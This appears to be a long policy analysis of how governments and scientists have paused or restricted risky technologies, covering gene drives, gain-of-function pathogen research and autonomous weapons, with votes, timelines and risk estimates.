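More than 160 organisations asked for a moratorium on gene drives at COP13 in Cancún in 2016. The parties declined, and they didn't agree on new rules for assessing the risk either. In ETC Group's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists complains that the parties blocked new guidance on gene drives and closed the expert group that could have written it.

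Two years later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, the parties called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to "only consider introducing" gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, under certain conditions. GMWatch, a campaigning news site, quotes the paragraph from the final draft. The conditions include a scientifically sound risk assessment for each case and measures for managing the risk. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, the parties give the "current uncertainties regarding engineered gene drives" as the reason for seeking consent.

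| | Sterile seeds, 2000 | Ocean fertilisation, 2008 | Gene drives, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to governments | Approve no field tests or sales | Ensure that none takes place | Consider releases only under conditions |
| Condition for going ahead | Scientific data for tests; ecological and social assessments for sales | Adequate science and a global control mechanism | Case-by-case risk assessment, risk management and, where appropriate, local consent |
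| Outside the restriction | Laboratory and greenhouse work | Small studies in coastal waters | Laboratory work |
| Known outdoor use since | None | LOHAFEX (2009), Haida dumping (2012) | None |

"Do not take place until", in the ocean fertilisation decision, and "only consider introducing when", in the gene drive decision, are nearly the same instruction. But the first decision requires a global control mechanism, which no government can create alone, while the second requires a risk assessment, which any government can commission and decide is good enough.

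This helps explain why both sides claimed the result. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reports that groups that had called for a moratorium hailed the decision. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), whose members support the research, describes the same decision as "cautious but supportive". The supporters' reading fits later events better. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol, the agreement on modified organisms under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), welcomed guidance on gene drives that the CBD describes as voluntary and meant for case-by-case assessment.

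Nobody has reported releasing an engineered gene drive into the wild. Target Malaria, the best-known research consortium in the field, has released modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, but they carried no gene drive, so their modification could not spread the way a drive does.

### The IUCN vote and the 2026 conference

Campaigners tried again in October 2025 at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose roughly 1,500 members include governments, conservation charities and indigenous peoples' organisations. They proposed a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species into natural ecosystems, which would have covered gene drives and other genetic modifications. They based their case on irreversibility. Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025), a press release on behalf of more than 90 organisations, warned of "irreversible harm to ecosystems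 and community livelihoods". Grist reports that indigenous-led groups and beekeeping organisations also lobbied for the moratorium.

IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the text put before its members, cites their 2004 resolution for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms. Farmers planted about 80 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2004 and now plant over 200 million. The 2025 text also included an alternative title that replaced "moratorium" with the softer "precautionary deferment".

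On 14 October the members adopted a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology separately. They considered the motion for a moratorium the next day. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025), Minderoo, an Australian foundation, tried to have the motion ruled out of order on the grounds that it contradicted the CBD's decision on gene drives, which campaigners for a moratorium had welcomed seven years earlier. Several members disputed Minderoo's objection, and the assembly voted to close the debate. It then approved five amendments to the motion but rejected the amended text.

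IUCN's *9th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the moratorium motion as "Not approved". Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* and Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) both put the margin at one vote, while the policy passed with 88 per cent. Neither gives vote totals for the moratorium. The Comité français de l'UICN's *Bilan du congrès mondial UICN 2025* (2025) explains that a motion needs a majority in each of two chambers, one for states and public bodies and one for non-governmental organisations, so a one-vote margin does not necessarily mean the whole membership was evenly split.

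Scientists were divided as well. More than a hundred signed an open letter against ruling out gene editing, and over a hundred scientists and conservation experts signed another in favour of the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents also argued from option value. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), a statement by an American group that funds genetic work on endangered species, praised the members for choosing to "expand rather than limit our options". Extinction is permanent too, and a conservationist who thinks that engineering might save a species has reason to fear delay. Supporters of the moratorium can reply that a failed rescue usually means losing one species that was already in danger, while an engineered organism that spreads could affect many others. This reply is strong against gene drives but much weaker against, say, a disease-resistant frog whose new gene has no special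 ability to spread.

The IUCN vote has no legal force. The CBD's parties took up the subject again at COP17 in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms among the nearly fifty adopted. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the key outcomes, has no separate section on either subject, so the parties are unlikely to have agreed to a moratorium on gene drives. They meet next in Quito in 2028.

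### Why the outcomes differed

The permanence of the possible damage does not explain how strictly the parties treated each technology. They were stricter with sterile seeds and ocean fertilisation than with gene drives, for which the claim of biological irreversibility was stronger. Sterile plants leave no descendants. Added iron stays in surface water for weeks and the resulting bloom dies within months, although years of large-scale fertilisation could lower oxygen in deep water for much longer. A gene drive that works as designed keeps spreading after people stop releasing it. Even so, the harm might not be permanent, because wild populations may evolve resistance and geneticists are developing drives that fade after some generations.

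Weak commercial demand explains more. Seed companies could protect their sales with patents, contracts and hybrid crops, whose saved seed performs poorly, and by the end of 1999 the largest of them had promised not to use sterile seeds. Buyers of carbon credits never showed much interest in ocean iron fertilisation. Yet few companies stood to make money from gene drives either. Target Malaria, for example, gets most of its money from charities, chiefly the Gates Foundation.

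Gene drives did have organised backers, whose purpose delegates found hard to oppose. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Delaying gene drives would therefore cause obvious and irreversible harm, which nobody could claim about delaying sterile seeds. Earlier in 2018, an African Union panel had recommended investing in gene drives for malaria control, and African governments that wanted the research to continue could block a moratorium simply by withholding consensus.

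The IUCN vote is a rough test of this explanation, because the uses considered there were mostly for conservation rather than for saving children's lives. The moratorium still lost, so a health benefit is not essential to defeating one. But it came within a vote of passing, whereas the CBD repeatedly refused to adopt one. The comparison is imperfect because charities vote at IUCN and the motion covered much more than gene drives.

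The history of sterile seeds is evidence against the idea that governments had less need of a moratorium by 2018 because the Cartagena Protocol already gave them a procedure for assessing modified organisms. The protocol had been in force for more than two years when the parties met in Curitiba, and they still rejected the words "case by case". Governments preferred case-by-case assessment when enough of them wanted some uses of a technology to go ahead.

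### Whether the pauses restrained anyone

Both of the CBD's pauses count as durable because they have lasted 26 and 18 years and most of those able to do the work have observed them. It is much harder to show that they stopped people who wanted to proceed.

Monsanto gave up sterile seeds before the parties acted, and the patent holder was based in a country outside the treaty. The 2006 dispute suggests that some governments wanted to keep the option open. The CBD decision and the laws in India and Brazil, which closed two very large seed markets, may have discouraged companies from reviving the idea. But no company tried and failed, so nobody can separate that effect from a lack of interest.

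Some people wanted to proceed with ocean fertilisation, and the best-known of them did. LOHAFEX sailed within eight months of the Bonn decision, and the Haida village's company dumped its iron from a hired boat four years after the decision. The pause probably had more effect on researchers, who need grants, ships and permits from governments. They carried out about a dozen open-ocean experiments between 1993 and 2009 and hardly any in the next fifteen years. The poor results from LOHAFEX must account for part of that decline, but oceanographers also blame legal uncertainty and the controversy itself. If they are right, the pause held back the people most likely to learn something, without stopping the Haida project.

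Gene drives have stayed in the laboratory without any moratorium because they are technically difficult and a national government must approve any release. A government can also stop a project already under way, as Burkina Faso's military government did in August 2025. It ordered Target Malaria to end all its work in the country and destroy its samples, days after the project had released another batch of mosquitoes without a gene drive.

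## Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Flu viruses, like gene drives, spread on their own after release. Some virologists alter flu viruses and other pathogens in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists and the US government have paused parts of this work three times since 2012. The first pause was voluntary and lasted a year. In the second, the government withheld federal money for just over three years. The third, which President Donald Trump ordered in May 2025, is still in force.

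Biologists call any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability a "gain of function", and such mutations often arise naturally. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that US policymakers came to use the term more narrowly, for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Virologists do gain-of-function research to learn how an animal virus could start to spread among people. If health agencies knew which changes to look for, they could watch for them in wild viruses, and manufacturers could prepare vaccines in advance. Much of the early work concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Critics think that safer research, such as work on universal vaccines, faster vaccine production or computer models, could bring the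 same benefits. Supporters reply that only gain-of-function experiments can prove that a wild virus could become able to cause a pandemic.

### Escape and publication

Critics of the research warn that the escape of a pandemic strain from a laboratory would be irreversible, because nobody could recall the strain. They also warn that publication is irreversible, because a malicious reader could use a finding at any later time.

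Past escapes partly support the biological claim. In 1977 a flu strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back almost unchanged. Most virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and the strain's descendants circulated for more than thirty years. But when SARS, a severe coronavirus disease, escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004, nine people caught it and one died before health officials stopped the outbreak. Whether officials can reverse an escape depends largely on the pathogen's transmissibility, which some gain-of-function experiments increase.

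### The voluntary flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, produced strains of H5N1 that spread among ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* on 20 December 2011 to publish only the main conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

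On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they would stop work leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and would halt experiments with the live strains they had already shown to spread among ferrets. Other flu research could continue. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, calls such suspensions "almost unheard of". CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* that the organisers modelled theirs partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

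The two groups of scientists paused for different reasons, however. Berg's committee had wanted to find out how dangerous its experiments were. The flu researchers already believed their work was necessary and their precautions adequate, so any learning during their pause was left to governments and the public. They had stopped "to provide time to explain the benefits", according to *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research*, an article in which Fouchier and others argued for resuming.

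The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed their safety rules. It ended on 23 January 2013 with a letter from 40 scientists, who supported resuming the work in countries that had dealt with the safety questions (CIDRAP, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). They reasoned that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close (MDedge, *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, 2013). The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet among the countries where work could resume (Brown, *Controversial bird flu research resume*, 2013). Kawaoka depended on US government money, so he could not restart (WGBH, *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research*, 2013). American funding rules followed a month later, and until then the US government, as funder, was holding back work that the scientists had agreed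 to resume.

The pause did not stop publication. The government's biosecurity advisers dropped their objection in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and the details of both studies were in print by June, as Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* notes. The knowledge critics had wanted to withhold therefore became public during the moratorium on the experiments that produced it. No misuse has come to light since. Kawaoka told reporters in 2013 that "the risk exists in nature already" and that failing to do the research was the real danger. If a natural pandemic strain had emerged during the pause, and the research would have helped people prepare for it, the pause would have caused an irreversible loss.

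### The funding pause of 2014

A run of accidents at US government laboratories revived the subject in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead, and workers clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but the Congressional Research Service lists them, along with the continuing debate over H5N1, among the reasons the White House paused funding on 17 October 2014.

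The pause stopped new federal money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. The White House also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it thought the pause covered, and later exempted some of them.

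Officials used the time to study risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote an assessment of more than 1,000 pages. It mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones because the data were too poor to estimate the absolute probability of an accident. In January 2017 the White House described the kind of review that would let funding resume. On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department, Health and Human Services, adopted a framework for reviewing projects likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

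The pause was converted into a review process, and the researchers whose work had prompted the pause were among the first to benefit. In early 2019 *Science* revealed that the department's panel had approved new flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. No other federal agency adopted a similar process. The department did not publish its panel's assessments or the number of proposals that scientists withdrew after referral, so outsiders could hardly tell how strict the reviews were.

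### How likely an escape is

Two months into the funding pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby tried to calculate the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

- The chance of an accidental infection. American records showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or 0.2 per cent for each laboratory in each year.
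- The chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could control. Published models put this between 5 and 60 per cent.
- The number of deaths if that happened.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a laboratory working for a year with a novel, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of deaths such a pandemic could cause and calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. These figures are averages over a great many years with no deaths and a very few with millions.

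The highest estimate is 700 times the lowest. Uncertainty about whether an infection would spread out of control accounts for a factor of about ten. The remaining factor of seventy comes from uncertainty about the size of the pandemic. The implied death toll runs from 20 million to 1.4 billion, mainly because an enhanced bird flu might kill 1 per cent of the people it infected or 60 per cent. The probability of uncontrolled spread also quantifies the claim that nobody can recall an escaped strain. Even in the most pessimistic model, four in ten accidental infections would die out.

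Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an accident in the Rotterdam laboratory would lead to onward transmission far less often than once every 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

The estimates differ mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted that record for the precautions at one. None of the four infections in that record involved a virus. The Rotterdam laboratory had better containment equipment than most, vaccinated its staff, and had antiviral drugs and quarantine ready. Fouchier lowered his risk estimate for each precaution in turn, and several such reductions together produce a very small number.

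Multiplying in this way is correct only if the precautions fail independently. If four safeguards each stop nine accidents in ten and fail independently, one accident in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one accident in a hundred defeats every safeguard at once, the four together can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of a hundred, however good each one is. Such an accident happened in 2014, when a CDC laboratory contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory, where nobody suspected a problem until chickens exposed to the sample died.

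Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weakness, because it rests on only four infections. By the usual statistical test, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year. An average for American laboratories also may not apply to one built for dangerous flu. But the statistical range spans about a factor of ten, whereas Fouchier's figure requires near-certainty that no unforeseen kind of failure exists. The lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is much more plausible than Fouchier's 33 billion years.

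Better records would reduce uncertainty about the rate of laboratory accidents. The Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that no single body collects accident reports and that institutions report under different rules. The three-year pause produced a new review process but left the accident rate about as uncertain as before, so it provided little of the learning that gives a pause its option value.

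### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

On 6 May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It merged the 2017 framework with the rules for "dual-use" research, legitimate work that someone could misuse. Its stricter category covered experiments that would make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or undermine existing immunity to it, if the pathogen was "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people. Such work could go ahead only if it passed review by the scientist's institution, the funding agency and, where there was one, the agency's parent department.

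The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already drawn up procedures for the 2024 rules. NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy.

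The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. It also ended such funding for foreign institutions in "countries of concern", including China, and in countries without adequate oversight. The NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 7 May, announced the agency's first steps. The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* summarises a second notice, from June, under which NIH would terminate its support for the foreign projects and suspend it for all other projects that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations.

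The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, which meant early September 2025. They took more than fourteen months.

| | 2012 pause | 2014 pause | 2025 pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 20 January 2012 | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Ended | 23 January 2013 | 19 December 2017 | Still in force in late November 2026 |
| Means | Scientists' promise | Federal funding | Federal funding |
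| Scope | H5N1 viruses that spread among mammals | Enhanced influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin, if enhanced in one of seven ways with serious consequences for society |
| Successor | National safety rules | Case-by-case review | Funding ban, with review of borderline projects |

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, bringing back an extinct agent, and making mirror organisms. The government released the policy on 28 July 2026. The White House science office had approved it on 20 July, according to a summary of the same title by ASPR,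 the health department's emergency-preparedness office. The ban has no end date, but officials must review the policy at least every four years.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. Under the policy, relevant experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which excludes technically possible but highly unlikely results. Agencies may fund such a project only after a single independent board has checked that it does not fall under the ban. The scientists must submit a plan for any changes needed to keep the experiment outside the prohibited category. The board should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency.

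The 2025 suspension remains in force after the new policy's approval, until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, NIH promises to lift the suspension at that point and process the flagged projects under the new rules. The policy sets the deadline for guidance at 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH's notice uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules, still showed NIH's requirements as pending and the projects as paused.

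Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and has since paused at least several more. About half of the 40 concern tuberculosis. Others involve antibodies and do not use a pathogen directly.

Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may otherwise use federal money to write software that designs new biological agents, and the ban applies only when they propose to make one. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence but does not ban such work. This leaves the older worry about publication largely unaddressed. The policy recognises that information can itself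 be a hazard, but a published design is as hard to withdraw as a published experiment. For papers on borderline projects, the policy only suggests that journal editors consider a stricter review.

Privately funded work is outside the ban as well. A university that takes federal money for the life sciences must check for such research on its premises and report it every year, whoever funds it. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all of this research in the United States would require a new statute.

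### The case for the policy and the case against

The government defends the policy on grounds of safety, clarity and independent oversight. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". ASPR says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, and expects the independent board to restore public trust. Bhattacharya has also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work.

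The point about independence is strong. Under the 2017 framework, NIH's parent department decided in private whether NIH could fund a risky project. The new board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations.

The claim of clarity has convinced fewer people. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told *Science* that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Both are possible under the text. Scientists first decide whether their own work is dangerous, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they say it is not. But a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

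Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether. Gronvall points out that scientists run experiments because they often can't predict the results. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from ASM, the American microbiologists' society, that the policy would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

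Critics of the policy have the stronger case on the tuberculosis projects. The policy expressly allows work on essential medical products, and reviewers must weigh the benefits of those products, but nobody can apply for that review until the guidance appears, and the projects are still waiting. Tuberculosis also spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden, uncontrollable pandemic that the original critics of gain-of-function research feared.

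### What brought the restriction back

After 2017, gain-of-function research was subject to a standing system of review, and the scientists who wanted tighter restrictions had failed to get them. The restriction returned in 2025 in a much broader form. Concern that pathogens could escape had persisted, and in January 2020, before COVID-19 became a pandemic, the government's biosecurity advisers were already discussing how to make the 2017 reviews more open. But that reform effort led to the 2024 policy, which would have let the research continue under closer supervision.

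COVID-19 changed who was asking for restrictions. The Congressional Research Service traces the renewed attention to the pandemic and the argument over its origin, and describes a series of bills, beginning in the 2021–22 Congress, to cut off funding. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus "likely emerged because of a laboratory or research-related accident". The minority's report held that both a laboratory accident and a natural origin remained plausible, and the origin is still unresolved.

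Trump took a side in this dispute in his order. He accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of approving funding in China, and said COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices". The ban on foreign funding also fits the political argument about Wuhan better than it fits a general theory of accidents, since accidents can happen in American labs too.

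The change in scope supports the same reading. The 2024 policy reserved its strictest reviews for pathogens that could spread uncontrollably among people, the closest any of these rules came to a test of irreversibility. The 2025 order and the 2026 policy dropped that requirement. The new policy mentions uncontrolled spread only as one example of harm, alongside others such as agricultural trade losses. A government concerned mainly that a released pandemic strain cannot be recalled would have had little reason to make this change, or to stop so much work on tuberculosis.

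Supporters of the ban could reply that the pandemic strengthened the original argument wherever the virus came from, because it showed what a new and highly transmissible virus can do. That is a fair point, and it probably explains why the order met some approval outside Trump's party. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from an organisation that works to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, welcomed parts of the order but warned that it also threatened crucial research. The original argument won two temporary pauses and a review process, but it took the pandemic and the suspicion that scientists had caused it to produce a ban.

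### Other countries and other funders

Restricting federal funding is an effective way to control research at American universities, as Kawaoka's enforced wait in 2013 showed, but it works poorly for everyone else. In 2023 Gryphon Scientific estimated that the private sector carries out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. University research can also escape federal review. In October 2022, after Boston University scientists described an altered coronavirus, NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiments beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for them itself.

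Research can also continue during a pause because of how the pause defines what it covers. During the 2014 pause, NIH funded a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers altered a bat coronavirus and found that the result could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have covered the study. Defenders answer that the unaltered virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it, and NIH reportedly also concluded that the project fell outside the pause. The work did not have to move to another country or find another funder, since NIH was already funding it in China while enforcing the pause.

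The 2026 policy closes that route by forbidding American funding for life-science research in countries of concern. Those countries can still fund the work themselves, and the United States loses whatever influence came with the grants. Before the ban, the Congressional Research Service warned that American researchers might move to countries with fewer restrictions or to companies outside federal oversight. The policy "encourages global cessation" of the research but includes no agreement for other governments to sign.

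Leakage matters more here than it did for sterile seeds, because a pandemic would also reach the countries that had stopped the work. The bills before Congress would close only part of the gap. One Senate bill from 2025 would suspend all federal research grants to any institution that conducts dangerous gain-of-function research. That would pressure a university doing this research with private money, but not a company that takes no federal grants.

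## Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons attack targets that no person has individually chosen. The governments that would have to declare a pause on them are also the buyers, whereas the sterile seeds and virus experiments that governments restricted were things companies and scientists wanted to pursue. In 2013 a UN investigator asked every state to stop making and using autonomous weapons until the world had agreed on rules, but no major military power did so. In November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks, governments gave themselves two more years to draft a text that may not be binding.

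### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. The person who activates the weapon may limit where and for how long it operates. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as a radar signal or the outline of a tank, and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by its pilot does not meet this definition.

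Governments dispute the definition of an autonomous weapon because it determines which of their own weapons a treaty would cover. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Both are autonomous under the American definition. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, covering only weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it while giving up almost nothing.

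The parties to the treaty made some progress in September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But in the process, American and Russian representatives removed a number of safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation.

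### From Heyns's moratorium to a campaign for a ban

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked each state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of "lethal autonomous robotics", to last until there was an international framework. He left basic research off the list.

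Governments capable of building these weapons said at the time that they had no plans to use them. Heyns answered that armies had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, but had begun using them to attack once they saw an advantage in it. His call for governments to act while their stated intentions still favoured restraint is an argument from entrenchment.

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It wanted a permanent ban, and welcomed a moratorium as a step towards one. The closest thing to a national moratorium was a Pentagon directive of November 2012 that generally confined fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, called it in effect a moratorium of up to ten years. But senior officials could approve exceptions, and the Pentagon's 2023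 revision kept a procedure for approving lethal systems.

### The open letters and the other arguments

AI researchers made the irreversibility argument most directly. In July 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They warned that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable", and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that any significant military power could mass-produce such weapons, which need no rare material, and that the weapons would then reach the black market. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

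In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons, warning that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." A first meeting of government experts had just been cancelled because some states had not paid their dues.

The letters combine two kinds of irreversibility. An arms race entrenches a weapon because no state will give it up while its rivals keep it. Cheap mass production spreads knowledge, since software is easy to copy and nobody can recall the copies. Neither is irreversible in the way a gene drive or an escaped virus might be, because weapons do not reproduce and armies have given weapons up before.

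The point about rare materials also weakens the 2015 letter's case for a ban. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, but autonomous weapons require no comparable input that inspectors could track. This would make their spread hard to reverse, but it would also make a ban hard to enforce.

The campaign itself relied more on other arguments:

- **Dignity.** A machine cannot understand what it means to kill a person, so it should never make that decision. Heyns thought that if this was right, no improvement in the technology could justify the weapons. The argument therefore supports a ban, and waiting adds nothing to it.
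- **Accountability.** If a weapon kills the wrong people by a route nobody foresaw, the commander, programmer and manufacturer may each have a good defence. Legislators could reduce this problem by assigning responsibility in advance, so it supports a pause until they have done so.
- **The laws of war.** Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Campaigners doubt that software can make these judgments. Better software might answer them, so this argument also fits a pause.

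Opponents of autonomous weapons used irreversibility to argue that governments had to act early, but they relied on human dignity and the laws of war to explain what was wrong with the weapons. Governments that rejected these moral and legal objections therefore had little reason to hurry.

### How the treaty gives every state a veto

Governments have negotiated about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention's prohibitions are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines and incendiary weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

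The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The rule is meant to keep the major military powers in the treaty. It also lets a state that would never have joined a new protocol stop the others from negotiating one.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to the creation of a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group depends on mandates that the parties renew, and these were short at first. The Netherlands Permanent Representation in Geneva's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the mandate for 2024 to 2026 was the first to run for three years, and that the parties had hoped for a result by the end of 2025. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The group adopted its final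 report on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026).

Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted on autonomous weapons every year. The table gives the votes in its disarmament committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
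| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

These majorities are large, but the Assembly asked for little. In 2023 it requested a report from the Secretary-General, in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". A state could vote for all three resolutions and still oppose a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and opposed the 2025 one.

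### The review conference of November 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) review the treaty about every five years, and their seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to back a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and to consider a procedural alternative if they could not agree on the mandate by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations.

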